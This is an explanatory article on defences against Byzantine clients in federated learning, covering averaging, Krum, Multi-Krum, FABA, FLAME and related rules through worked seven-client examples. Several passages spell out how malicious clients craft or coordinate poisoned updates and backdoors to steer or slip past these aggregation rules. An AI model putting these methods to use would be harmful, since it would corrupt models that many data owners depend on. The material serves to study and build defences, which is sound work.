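# Discarding Updates Far from the Majority: Distance-Based and Dimension-Based Defences in Federated Learning

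## What does the server see in federated learning, and how can one client spoil the average?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners hold and do not pool. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server combines these changes and sends back an improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, introduced the method and its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph would make excellent training data for a keyboard or photo app but is too private to copy into a data centre. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner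 and colleagues, 2024) reviews the production systems of this kind that Google, Apple and Meta run.

In federated learning, the server builds the model from client updates that it cannot audit. If it simply averages them, one bad update can ruin the result. Researchers have proposed many rules that discard updates far from the majority, but these rules can also discard updates from honest clients with unusual data.

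### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, usually somewhere between 500 and 10,000 of them for a model trained on phones. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe a typical round in five steps:

1. The server selects some clients from those available. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on free wi-fi.
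2. The server sends the selected clients the current model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and obtains an update: a list of numbers, one for every parameter, that describes how the model should change.
4. The server turns all the updates of the round into one change. The function that does this is the aggregation rule.
5. The server applies the change, and the next round starts from the new model.

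In its ordinary form the aggregation rule is an average in which clients with more data count for more. Suppose n clients take part, and client k holds m_k of the m training examples. Client k computes its gradient g_k, the direction in which the model's error on that client's data rises fastest. The server then takes a step the opposite way, with a step size η:

new model = old model − η · (m_1·g_1 + m_2·g_2 + … + m_n·g_n) / m

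The weighted average in this formula equals the gradient the server would have computed if it had held all m examples itself. So when the clients are honest, averaging gives the right answer on data the server has never seen.

McMahan and colleagues named this version FedSGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training a model by taking many small steps to reduce its error. FedSGD needs many rounds, and phones upload slowly, so they had each client do more work between uploads. In Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, each client takes many steps on its own data, and the server averages the resulting models. Many systems instead send the difference between the models before and after local training, which is equivalent. A client with 600 examples that trains in batches of 10 and goes through its data five times takes 300 steps before it uploads. If each client takes a single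 step on all its data at once, FedAvg is the same as FedSGD.

FedAvg needed between 10 and 100 times fewer rounds in the 2016 experiments, and it and its variants are still among the most popular algorithms in practice. However, after several local steps the average no longer equals the gradient on the pooled data, because each client has been fitting its own examples. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, noted that long local training makes the clients' updates vary more. Any rule that judges an update by its distance from the others has to allow for that extra spread.

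### Phones and hospitals

Federated learning on phones or other small devices is called cross-device, and it can involve millions of them. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. Under Google's earlier system, training a Japanese language model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point, and 8.5 million of them contributed. Any one phone has little influence at this scale. For an English model, a phone could take part in at most 8 of the first 5,000 rounds.

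In the cross-silo setting, the clients are institutions, typically between 2 and 100 of them, and usually every client takes part in every round. Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026), in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP*, fine-tuned a model on synthetic chest X-rays at two sites, one in Britain and one in Thailand. Weight updates, patient counts, performance figures and logs left each site, but the images stayed. Larger networks exist, including one of nine hospitals in Québec. However, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects and found that adoption was limited. The best-known production systems are still cross-device.

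Because of this difference in scale, a hostile phone can send a bad update in a handful of rounds at most, while a hostile hospital in a group of ten can send one every round and adjust it after seeing how the model changes.

### Why the server cannot check an update

Each client sends the server a list of numbers, often millions of them, with nothing that ties them to real data. To verify an update, the server would have to repeat the client's computation, which requires the data that federated learning keeps on the client. The server also cannot check the example count m_k, which sets the client's weight in the average.

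This matters even when every client is honest. Garcia-Dias and colleagues report that a preprocessing error once fed X-rays to their model sideways, which lowered every performance figure without producing an error message. They could find the fault because they could inspect the pipeline. A server that receives only updates cannot do so, and Avent and colleagues give inverted pixels as a similar bug that the server cannot detect directly.

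Some systems further limit what the server sees by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. Google has used it for Gboard. This protects users, since an individual update can reveal a lot about the data used to compute it. But it also prevents the server from applying a rule that compares updates, unless the rule is redesigned to work with the cryptography.

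Checking the client's software is another option, though Daly and colleagues concede in their 2024 review that verifying work on the client's side can be difficult. Google's newest Gboard system avoids this problem by computing the gradients on the server. Phones upload encrypted training data, which only pre-approved programs inside secure server hardware can decrypt and process. The operator still cannot read the data. A dishonest phone could presumably still upload invented typing, but it could no longer send an arbitrary list of numbers as its update. Most research on defences assumes the older arrangement, in which clients can send any numbers they choose.

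### Byzantine clients and what they want

Computer scientists call a component of a system Byzantine if it may behave in any way. The word comes from a 1982 puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan of attack while some of them send false messages. A Byzantine client in federated learning may send the server anything, such as random numbers, an old update or a vector that an attacker has carefully computed. NIST, the American standards agency, also counts dropping out, impersonating another participant and submitting poisoned data as Byzantine behaviour.

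Malice is only one possible cause of a Byzantine failure. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) also mentions stalled processes and bias in how the data is distributed among the machines. On that reading, a client that does everything right with an unusual sample counts as a failure. This is unhelpful in federated learning, where unusual samples are normal. It is better to classify clients by their conduct. An honest client follows the protocol on whatever data it has, while a Byzantine client may deviate from it.

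An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse at everything, while a targeted attack tries to change its answers on a few chosen inputs and leave the rest alone. The best-known targeted attack is the backdoor. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The finished model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but labels any green car with the mark as a bird. Overall accuracy barely changes, so testing it will not reveal the attack. The poisoned updates may also look normal. In one experiment Avent and colleagues describe, attackers who controlled 10% of the devices planted a backdoor even though the server was running anomaly detectors.

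Attacks also differ in method. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data and lets the normal program run. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, which gives more freedom because corrupted data can produce only some of the updates an attacker might want to send. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 50 papers on defences, describes an attacker who controls 20% of the clients as a common benchmark. That would be a large number of hospitals, or millions of phones in a phone network.

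### When honest clients differ

If the training examples were assigned to clients at random, each client would hold a representative sample of the whole. Such data is called IID, for independent and identically distributed. Honest updates would then differ only because of random sampling, and those from clients with more data would vary less.

Real clients hold non-IID data because each one collects its own. When a keyboard learns to predict the next word, for example, a teenager in Glasgow and a lawyer in Delhi type different words and emoji, and they may finish the same phrase differently. A cancer centre sees many more tumours than a village clinic, and two scanners can render the same tumour differently. One client may also have far more data than another. Each client's update pulls the model toward that client's own data, so the updates point in different directions even when every client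 is honest. This is called heterogeneity.

To study heterogeneity, experimenters usually divide a public dataset among simulated clients. The most common method today is the Dirichlet split. For each client, the experimenter draws a random list of proportions that add up to one from a Dirichlet distribution and uses it as the client's mix of classes, say 60% cats, 30% trucks and 10% frogs. A parameter α sets how uneven the lists are. With a very large α all clients get nearly the same mix, and with α close to zero each client gets a single class.

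Hsu and colleagues turned an earlier version of this recipe into an adjustable scale. They gave 100 clients 500 images each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and tried eight values of α. Plain averaging did worse as α shrank, even though no client was attacking. With five clients reporting per round, its accuracy fell to around 35% on the most uneven splits, while a model trained on the pooled data reached 86%.

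The same value of α can mean different things in different papers. Hsu and colleagues (2019) divide α among the classes, so with ten classes each gets a tenth of it. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives each class the full α and treats 0.5 as severe heterogeneity. With α = 0.5 and ten classes, two pictures drawn at random from one client's mix belong to the same class about 70% of the time under the first convention and about 25% of the time under the second. With no skew, the figure would be 10%. The Dirichlet split also varies only how often each class occurs, while real clients differ in other ways too, as the scanners do.

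### One client is enough

Averaging copes tolerably well with differences between honest clients' updates, but it has no protection against a client that sends whatever it likes. Blanchard and colleagues proved this in 2017 for every rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds the results.

Call the updates V_1 to V_n and the weights λ_1 to λ_n. The server computes

F = λ_1·V_1 + λ_2·V_2 + … + λ_n·V_n

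Let client n be Byzantine, and let U be the result that it wants, which can be any vector whatever. Write S for the part of the sum that comes from everybody else. The Byzantine client sends

V_n = (U − S) / λ_n

The server multiplies this by λ_n and gets U − S. It adds S, the contribution of the others, and is left with U.

If three clients send 2, 3 and 4, their updates add up to 9. A fourth client can make the average of all four −10 by sending −49, which brings the total to −40.

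The result covers any average whose weights the server fixes in advance, including the plain average, where every weight is 1/n, and the average weighted by example counts. Setting the attacker's weight to zero would stop the attack, but the server would first have to know which client is the attacker. The server can instead let the weights depend on the updates themselves. The rule is then no longer linear, so the proof does not apply.

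The proof assumes that the Byzantine client knows S, and Blanchard and colleagues grant it full knowledge of the other updates. In practice, a rough estimate of S is enough. If the fourth client in the example believes that the others add up to 8, it sends −48 and the average comes out at −9.75, close to its target of −10. An attacker that takes part in every round can freeze training by aiming for U = 0 each time, or make the model steadily worse by choosing a U that increases the loss.

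An attacker who controls one phone is hindered by the size of the update needed. To move an average of 6,500 phones by some amount, that phone must send an update that is off by 6,500 times that amount. A server can take away most of the attacker's influence by capping the length of each update, as systems with formal privacy guarantees commonly do. Avent and colleagues suggest that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant among phones but could have an enormous impact among institutions. That seems right if updates are capped, but without a cap, an attacker with one phone can move the model anywhere in a single round.

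### Seven updates

A small example shows the damage in a form that one can check by hand. Seven clients take part in a round, with equal weights, and the model has only two parameters. The server receives these updates:

| Client | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 6 | −6 | 1 |
| 7 | −6 | 1 |

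Clients 1 to 5 roughly agree. Their updates add up to (5, 5), so their average is (1, 1). Clients 6 and 7 add (−12, 2), which brings the total to (−7, 7) and the average of all seven to (−1, 1).

The average agrees with the updates from clients 1 to 5 on the second parameter but not on the first, which those five clients would raise by about 1 and the server lowers by 1. The updates from clients 6 and 7 could have come from two attackers working together, or from two hospitals whose patients resemble each other's but not those at the other clients. The server would receive the same fourteen numbers in either case.

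## Why does it seem natural to discard updates far from the majority?

Most people who looked at those seven updates and had to choose a direction for the model would follow clients 1 to 5. They nearly agree, there are five of them, and clients 6 and 7 are a long way off. A large family of defences automates this judgement. The server compares the updates in a round, discards whatever lies far from the majority and combines the rest. The reasoning has four premises:

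1. Most clients are honest.
2. Honest updates lie close together.
3. A harmful update lies far from the honest ones.
4. The middle of the honest cluster is a good stand-in for the honest average, which the server would use if it knew who was honest.

Papers seldom state all four premises, but many state some. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that distance-based methods rely on honest clients clustering. In *FL-OA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) say this kind of defence assumes that most devices are benign and that malicious updates are geometrically far from benign ones. Any of the premises could fail, and later sections test each of them, but there are good reasons to start with them.

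### One wild value

The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, describe the approach as fitting the majority of the data first and then flagging the points that deviate from that fit. They start with five measurements of a length:

6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31, 6.28

The mean is 6.29. If somebody mistakenly records the fourth value as 63.1, the mean rises to 17.65, nearly three times the true length. The median, the middle value after sorting, stays at 6.28.

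Statisticians compare estimates by their breakdown value, the smallest share of the observations that someone would have to replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. The mean of n values has a breakdown value of 1/n, since one bad value is enough. The median's is about 50%, and no estimate that moves along with the data can do better. Suppose five clients send values near 1 and five send values near 1,000. Any number the server chooses is about 500 or more away from one of the groups, and the server can't tell from the ten values alone which group is honest.

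The condition that the estimate moves with the data matters because, as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out, a constant estimate has a breakdown value of 1. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) give the equivalent example for training in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. No attacker can affect a server that outputs zero every round, but the model learns nothing.

With an honest majority the median has a further property, and Blanchard and colleagues compare part of their own proof to it. If at most f of n values are Byzantine and n is greater than 2f, the median always lies between honest values. Take the first parameter in the seven-client example, sorted:

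−6, −6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2

The median is 0.9, close to the honest average of 1. Four of the seven values are at or above the median and four are at or below it, so even with three Byzantine clients, each group would contain an honest value and the median would lie within the honest range. With only clients 6 and 7 Byzantine, the median stays between 0.9 and 1.1 whatever they send. If two of the other clients joined them, the four could put the median anywhere.

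Robust statistics also explains why the server should be wary of measuring distance from the average. A common outlier test subtracts the mean from each value, divides by the standard deviation and flags any score above, say, 2.5. In the faulty measurements, 63.1 scores only 1.79, because it has pulled the mean toward itself and raised the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. Even a larger error would not be flagged, since no value among five can score above 1.79. Rousseeuw and Hubert call this masking. When they measure from the median and use a median-based estimate of the spread, 63.1 scores 1,277.5.

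### The majority in each round

An attacker would need to control millions of phones to outnumber the honest clients in a phone network. Hospitals usually know who the other members are, and an accident such as the sideways X-rays is unlikely to happen at more than half of them at once unless they share the same software.

The method also needs an honest majority. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) describes several of the main rules as implicit majority votes, which may fail when there are too many Byzantine clients. Some rules need much more than a bare majority. The survey puts the limit on Byzantine clients at half for the median but just under a quarter for Bulyan, which first selects whole updates and then trims individual values.

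These defences need an honest majority among the clients that report in each round, which an honest majority in the whole population does not guarantee. Suppose 20% of a large population is Byzantine and the server picks ten clients at random. At least half of the ten will be Byzantine in about 3% of rounds, or roughly a hundred times in 3,000 rounds. With a hundred clients per round, this practically never happens.

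### Why honest updates should agree

We have the most reason to expect honest updates to lie close together when all clients sample the same data. Blanchard and colleagues assume that each honest worker draws its examples uniformly and independently. Each worker's gradient then equals the true gradient plus a random error that averages to zero, so the honest gradients scatter around the true gradient.

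The size of the scatter depends on how many examples each client uses. Let σ² be a bound on the variance of a gradient computed from one example, and let B be the batch size, the number of examples a client averages over. Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, give both steps of the calculation. Averaging over B examples divides the variance by B. Two honest clients make independent errors around the same true gradient, so their variances add up:

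expected squared distance between two honest updates ≤ 2σ² / B

The typical distance between honest updates is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size B, so a batch 100 times larger brings them ten times closer together. A gradient computed on 600 examples has about 1/24 of the standard deviation of a gradient computed on one.

However, for a fixed amount of computation, a client that uses larger batches can make fewer updates. Yang and colleagues worked out which batch size minimises their bound on the training error, and found in both theory and experiments that the best batch size grows with the fraction of Byzantine clients. They also found that large batches lowered accuracy even without an attack. To limit this drop, they rescaled the combined update to a fixed length in every round.

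This picture comes from data centres, where the premise holds because one company owns all the data and can shuffle it among its machines. Federated clients collect their own data, and nobody can shuffle it between them. Many researchers have kept the assumption anyway. Khan and colleagues found that around half of the 50 papers in their survey used IID data.

### Why harm should show up as distance

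An attacker who wants to move an average a long way has to send something extreme, as the client that sent −49 did. If clients 6 and 7 had to keep their first value within the honest range of 0.8 to 1.2, they could lower the average of all seven only from 1 to 0.94, by sending 0.8 each. So the server does not need to catch every attacker. It can discard the distant updates, which do the real damage, and any malicious updates that remain will be close enough to the majority to have little effect.

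This is probably the best argument for this family of defences, but it covers only a single round, and the more spread out the honest updates are, the more room it leaves the attacker. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) add in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that the approach suits attacks with obvious effects on the parameters, such as label flipping, in which the attacker trains on wrongly labelled data.

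Discarding distant updates also relies on the reverse inference, from "far away" to "harmful", which follows from the third premise only if honest updates are never far away. Rousseeuw and Hubert warn against the same inference. In one of their datasets, 47 stars from a single cluster, four giant stars make the standard fitted line slope the wrong way. A robust fit follows the other stars and shows the giants to be outliers, yet their measurements are correct. Rousseeuw and Hubert advise investigating outliers before deciding what to do with them. The server in federated learning has no data with which to investigate distant updates, so it discards them.

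The fourth premise, that the middle of the cluster is accurate enough to use, follows from the second, because if all the honest updates lie close to their average, so does any point among them. The server does not need the exact average. A small enough step still reduces the model's error as long as the combined update's distance from the true gradient is less than the gradient's length. Using the middle does lose some precision, since on normally distributed data a median needs about 57% more observations than a mean to be equally accurate.

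### Whole updates or single values

A server can apply the idea in two ways. A distance-based rule compares whole updates and drops some clients for the round. The best known, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. A dimension-based rule treats each parameter separately and drops extreme values, as the median and the trimmed mean do. The trimmed mean cuts the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Clients 6 and 7 each sent −6 and 1. A distance-based rule that rejects these clients loses both values, while a dimension-based rule can drop the −6 and keep the ordinary 1.

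The choice matters more as models grow, because a distance adds up the squared differences over all parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and the honest values for each one have a standard deviation of 0.01. Two honest updates are then about 14 apart. An update that matches the honest average everywhere except in one parameter, where it is off by 5, is only about 11 from a typical honest update. It therefore looks more normal by distance than an honest update does, even though that one value is 500 standard deviations from the average. A dimension-based rule would drop the value, but it ignores whether the values it keeps belong together. In the seven-client example, the medians are 0.9 and 1.0, a pair that no client sent.

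Distance-based rules, which judge each update as a whole, are more efficient than dimension-based rules when cryptography conceals the updates. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, explain that distance-based rules rely mainly on addition and multiplication, which are more efficient on concealed numbers than the comparisons that dimension-based rules need. Even so, the servers took about four hours to run a single round of FLAME, a distance-based rule, with 32 clients and a mid-sized image model.

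### Rival names and neighbouring defences

Surveys name and group these rules differently. Khan and colleagues distinguish vector-wise from dimension-wise filtering. Shi and colleagues distinguish distance-based from statistics-based defences, as do Li, Wan and colleagues (2022) in *Shielding Federated Learning*. Other surveys, including *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), put both kinds in one class.

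| Source | Rules that drop whole updates | Rules that drop single values |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | vector-wise filtering | dimension-wise filtering |
| Shi and colleagues; Li and colleagues | distance-based | statistics-based |
| *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* | distance-based | coordinate-wise |
| *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* | geometric-based | geometric-based |
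| Raj P V and colleagues | statistical-feature-based | statistical-feature-based |

The labels do not always match what a rule does. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, yet Shi and colleagues class it as statistics-based. They class FoolsGold as distance-based, although it treats closeness as suspicious. It gives low weights to clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction, on the theory that attackers working together resemble one another more than honest clients do. It would give clients 6 and 7 low weights simply because their updates are identical.

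Khan and colleagues distinguish filtering, which removes updates or parts of them, from defences that modify or reweight updates. Clipping modifies an update by shortening it if it exceeds a set length, while keeping its direction. Reweighting gives a suspicious client less influence. The categories overlap, since giving a client a weight of zero removes its update.

In other defences, the server uses its own data to judge updates. It may test whether an update raises the model's error on that data, or compare the update with one it has trained on a small trusted dataset. According to *FL-OA*, defences with a trusted dataset do not need an honest majority, but privacy rules can make such a dataset hard to obtain. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean need no data on the server, so they can only compare clients' updates with each other.

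## How do distance-based rules choose which clients to drop?

To discard the updates that lie far from the majority, the server needs to measure how far away each one is. Blanchard and colleagues considered a rule based on each update's total distance to all the others, but rejected it before settling on Krum because two clients working together can defeat it.

### The update closest to all the others

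Under this simple rule, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to all the others, uses the update with the smallest total and discards the rest. In the seven-client example, client 3 has the smallest total at 93.05, followed by client 5 with 96.20 and client 1 with 98.30. The server applies client 3's update, (0.8, 1.1), which is a reasonable result. But clients 6 and 7 influenced the choice, since client 3 was chosen only because it is closer to them than any other client in the cluster.

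Their influence comes from a property of squared distances. Let A be the plain average of the updates V_1 to V_n, and write ‖x‖ for the length of a vector x. Then for any point U

‖U − V_1‖² + … + ‖U − V_n‖² = n · ‖U − A‖² + a constant

where the constant does not depend on U. The update with the smallest total is therefore the one nearest to the plain average, and a single client can move the average wherever it likes.

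A single attacker cannot do much by moving the average. If one of seven clients sends an extreme update, the average moves only a seventh of the way toward it, so the honest updates stay closer to the average than the attacker's does. With two attackers, one can move the average while the other sends an update that matches it.

Suppose clients 6 and 7 want to lower the first parameter by 9. Client 6 sends (−59, 1). The first six updates add up to (−54, 6), so their average is (−9, 1), and client 7 sends that average. Adding a value equal to the average does not change it, so client 7's update is also the average of all seven. Its total is about 3,000, lower than the best honest total of about 3,673, so the server applies (−9, 1). The attackers do not need to know the honest updates exactly, because the honest clients are about 10 away from the average and client 7 only has to be closer than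 that. With more than two attackers, all but one can send updates far from the rest while the last one sends the average.

### Krum

The attack works because the total includes the distance to client 6, which is enormous for everyone. Krum leaves out the largest distances. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan of the late eighth century who attacked the Byzantine Empire. The server does the following:

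1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it takes the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances, where f is the number of Byzantine clients the rule should withstand.
3. It adds them up to get the update's score.
4. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. If there is a tie, the client with the lowest number wins.

With seven clients and f = 2, each score covers three neighbours:

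| Client | Nearest three | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1, 5, 4 | 0.05 + 0.13 + 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 0.05 + 0.13 + 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.10 + 0.13 + 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.10 + 0.13 + 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 7, 3, 5 | 0 + 46.25 + 47.70 | 93.95 |
| 7 | 6, 3, 5 | 0 + 46.25 + 47.70 | 93.95 |

Krum returns client 1's update, (1, 1), which happens to equal the average of clients 1 to 5. Clients 6 and 7 sent identical updates, so the distance between them is zero, but each client's score counts three neighbours, and the other two are in the distant cluster. Krum also resists the colluding pair, because client 7 at (−9, 1) would score about 294 and client 6 would score in the thousands, while client 1 would still score 0.20.

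The number of neighbours counted has to be large enough that an attacker's neighbours cannot all be other attackers, and small enough that honest clients don't have to count distant attackers. The score of an honest update is based on its distances to the n − 1 other updates, leaving out the f + 1 farthest. At most f of those can be Byzantine, so at least one is honest. Every update that is counted is at least as close as that honest one, so the score stays small whatever the attackers send.

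Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires 2f + 2 < n. Seven clients can therefore withstand two attackers, ten can withstand three and a hundred can withstand 48. If the server set f = 3 with seven clients, each score would cover only two neighbours. Three attackers who sent the same update would each score zero, and the server would select their update.

Blanchard and colleagues did not know whether this limit could be relaxed. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) showed in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* that it can be, by counting n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than the original rule. The modified rule works whenever f is below n/2, so it can withstand three attackers among seven clients. Papers call both versions by much the same name, so two implementations of Krum may choose different clients.

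Most of Krum's computation goes into the distances between clients' updates. The number of distances grows with the square of the number of clients, and calculating each one involves every parameter in the model. A round with ten hospitals requires 45 distances, which is trivial, but a Gboard round with 6,500 phones would require about 21 million. Plain averaging reads each update only once.

When cryptography hides the updates from the server, computing the distances between them takes even more work. Zhang and colleagues reduce this work by randomly projecting each update onto a much shorter list of numbers and measuring the distances between those lists. The servers then average the original versions of the updates that pass. Because the shorter lists preserve distances only approximately, a malicious update may still pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore cap the magnitude of the updates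 they keep, which limits the damage.

### Multi-Krum

Krum uses only one update per round, so if 6,500 phones train, the model learns from one phone's data and the work of the other 6,499 is wasted. Multi-Krum keeps m updates and averages them.

Blanchard and colleagues described two ways to select m updates. In the first, the server runs Krum, sets aside the selected update, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has m. This can go wrong in a small group. In the seven-client example, client 1 is selected first and client 2 second, on a tie. Five updates are then left, and each score covers only one neighbour. Clients 6 and 7 sent identical updates, so both score zero, and client 6 is selected third. Blanchard and colleagues guard against this by requiring n − m to be greater than 2f + 2, which rules out this method for seven clients with f = 2.

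In the second version, the server computes the scores once and keeps the m clients with the lowest scores. With the seven clients and m = 5, it keeps clients 1 to 5, whose average is (1, 1), the same result as Krum. This takes less computation than recalculating the scores m times. Multi-Krum now usually refers to this version, although in 2017 Blanchard and colleagues had a proof only for the repeated one. Farhadkhani and colleagues later proved a guarantee for the single-pass version with their extra neighbour.

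Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, cite many papers in which practitioners prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and several comparisons in which it learns faster and resists attacks better. The bound they derived on its error is lowest when m = n − f, the largest number they allow. Some software keeps fewer updates by default. The documentation in Calicarpa's *Krum / Multi-Krum* gives n − f − 2, which would be three of the seven clients, and Flower, a widely used framework for federated learning, keeps one, according to Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025).

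### The tightest group

Blanchard and colleagues also considered a rule in which the server searches for the majority directly. The server measures the diameter of every possible group of n − f updates, which is the largest distance between any two updates in the group, and averages the group with the smallest diameter. Farhadkhani and colleagues trace this rule, called minimum diameter averaging, to a 1985 proposal by Rousseeuw. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) uses it with any n of at least 2f + 1.

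With f = 2, seven clients can form 21 groups of five. The group of clients 1 to 5 has a diameter of 0.63, and every other group has a diameter of at least 7, so the server averages the updates from clients 1 to 5 and gets (1, 1).

An attacker's update can enter the chosen group only if it is close to every other update in it. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, by their measure, the rule's worst-case error is at most twice the smallest any rule could achieve. But the number of possible groups grows so fast that only small federations can use the rule. There are 4,845 groups for 20 clients with f = 4, about 28 million for 32 clients with f = 9, and more than 10²⁰ for 100 clients with f = 20. Krum compromises by applying the idea of looking only at a majority to each update's nearest neighbours, which the server can find quickly.

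### Removing one update at a time

In FABA (Fast Aggregation algorithm against Byzantine Attacks), the server averages all the updates, removes the one farthest from that average, and repeats this with the remaining updates until it has removed f updates. It then applies the average of the rest.

In the seven-client example, the first average is (−1, 1). Clients 6 and 7 are both 5 away from it, while the farthest honest client is about 2.2 away, so the server removes one of them, client 6. The average of the remaining six is (−0.17, 1). Client 7 is now 5.83 away, so the server removes it next, and the average of the remaining five is (1, 1).

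FABA can measure distances from the average, even though one client can easily move it, because it assumes the attackers are a minority. If a share α of the clients is Byzantine, the average lies α of the way from the honest average to the attackers' average. Here α is 2/7 and the two averages are 7 apart, so the overall average is 2 from the honest average and 5 from the attackers' average. As long as α is below a half and the attackers are far enough away, at least one of them is farther from the overall average than any honest client.

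*FABA* (Xia, Tao and colleagues, 2019) shows that if every honest update lies within ε of the honest average, every surviving update lies within ε / (1 − 2α) of it, where α is the fraction of clients that are attackers. For the seven clients, ε is about 0.32, so any attacker's update that survives is within about 0.74 of (1, 1). The bound weakens as α approaches half, and at 45% it is ten times ε. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) gives a different guarantee for FABA, which holds only if fewer than a third of the clients are Byzantine.

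FABA computes fewer distances than Krum when f is small, because each pass compares the remaining updates with a single average. With 32 clients and nine removals, it computes 252 distances, compared with 496 for Krum. But if f grows in proportion to n, the number of distances FABA computes also grows with the square of n.

Xia and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits using 32 workers, 9 of which sent random noise. After ten passes over the data, the network reached 95% accuracy with FABA and 81% with Krum. Each worker computed its gradient on only four images, so Krum used four images per step while FABA used 92. The result shows how much Krum loses by keeping only one update, but it is little evidence of whether FABA is better than Multi-Krum, which they did not test. Random noise is also a mild attack, since it is not designed to resemble honest updates.

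### Comparing directions

An attacker can increase an update's effect by making it longer, so some rules ignore length and compare only directions. Multiplying an update by 100 does not change the angle it makes with the others.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, designed their rule against backdoors. They distinguish three kinds of backdoored update: some point in an unusual direction, some are unusually long, and some look much like honest updates. FLAME has a step for each:

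1. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates and groups them with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that works out the number of clusters for itself. It accepts only a cluster that contains more than half the clients and drops everyone else.
2. It finds the median length of all the updates, including the dropped ones, and shortens any kept update that is longer.
3. It averages the kept updates and adds random noise to every parameter, in order to blur any backdoor that remains.

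In the seven-client example, the updates from clients 1 to 5 point within about 17 degrees of one another, while those from clients 6 and 7 point more than 110 degrees away from all of them. FLAME therefore keeps clients 1 to 5. The median length is 1.5, so FLAME shortens client 4's update from 1.70 to 1.5. The average before FLAME adds noise is about (0.97, 0.97).

FLAME requires a cluster to contain more than half the clients and drops every smaller group, however many there are. This solves problems with an earlier defence, Auror, which sorts updates into two clusters and drops the smaller. Auror drops honest clients even when nobody is attacking. An attacker can also get poisoned updates into the same cluster as honest ones by planting two different backdoors at once or having some clients send random updates.

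With FLAME, the server does not need to know f, but it must choose how much noise to add. The standard deviation of the noise is the median update length multiplied by a factor that depends on two settings from differential privacy, a method of limiting how much any one record can affect a result. Too little noise leaves the backdoor in place, and too much damages the model. Nguyen and colleagues prove for linear models that removing deviant updates reduces the noise needed, but they rely on experiments for neural networks.

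FoolsGold also compares directions, but it gives a tight group less weight instead of keeping it. The rule therefore does not depend on an honest majority, and Shi and colleagues list no limit on the number of attackers. However, it relies on honest clients being different from one another. In the seven-client example, clients 2 and 5 point within one degree of each other, so a rule that penalises similar directions would penalise them almost as much as clients 6 and 7. A lone attacker can also escape the penalty because no other client sends a similar update.

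FoolsGold and Multi-Krum thus have complementary weaknesses. According to Shi and colleagues, FoolsGold alone gives lower accuracy than training without attackers, but combining it with Multi-Krum brings accuracy close to that level. They also describe MAB-RFL, which first drops updates that are too similar in direction and then looks for outliers among the rest.

### The geometric median

The geometric median limits the influence of distant updates without dropping any. It is the point z that minimises

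‖z − V_1‖ + ‖z − V_2‖ + … + ‖z − V_n‖

The plain average instead minimises the sum of the squared distances, which gives an update more pull on z the farther away it is. Without the squares, every update pulls on z with the same strength, and only its direction matters.

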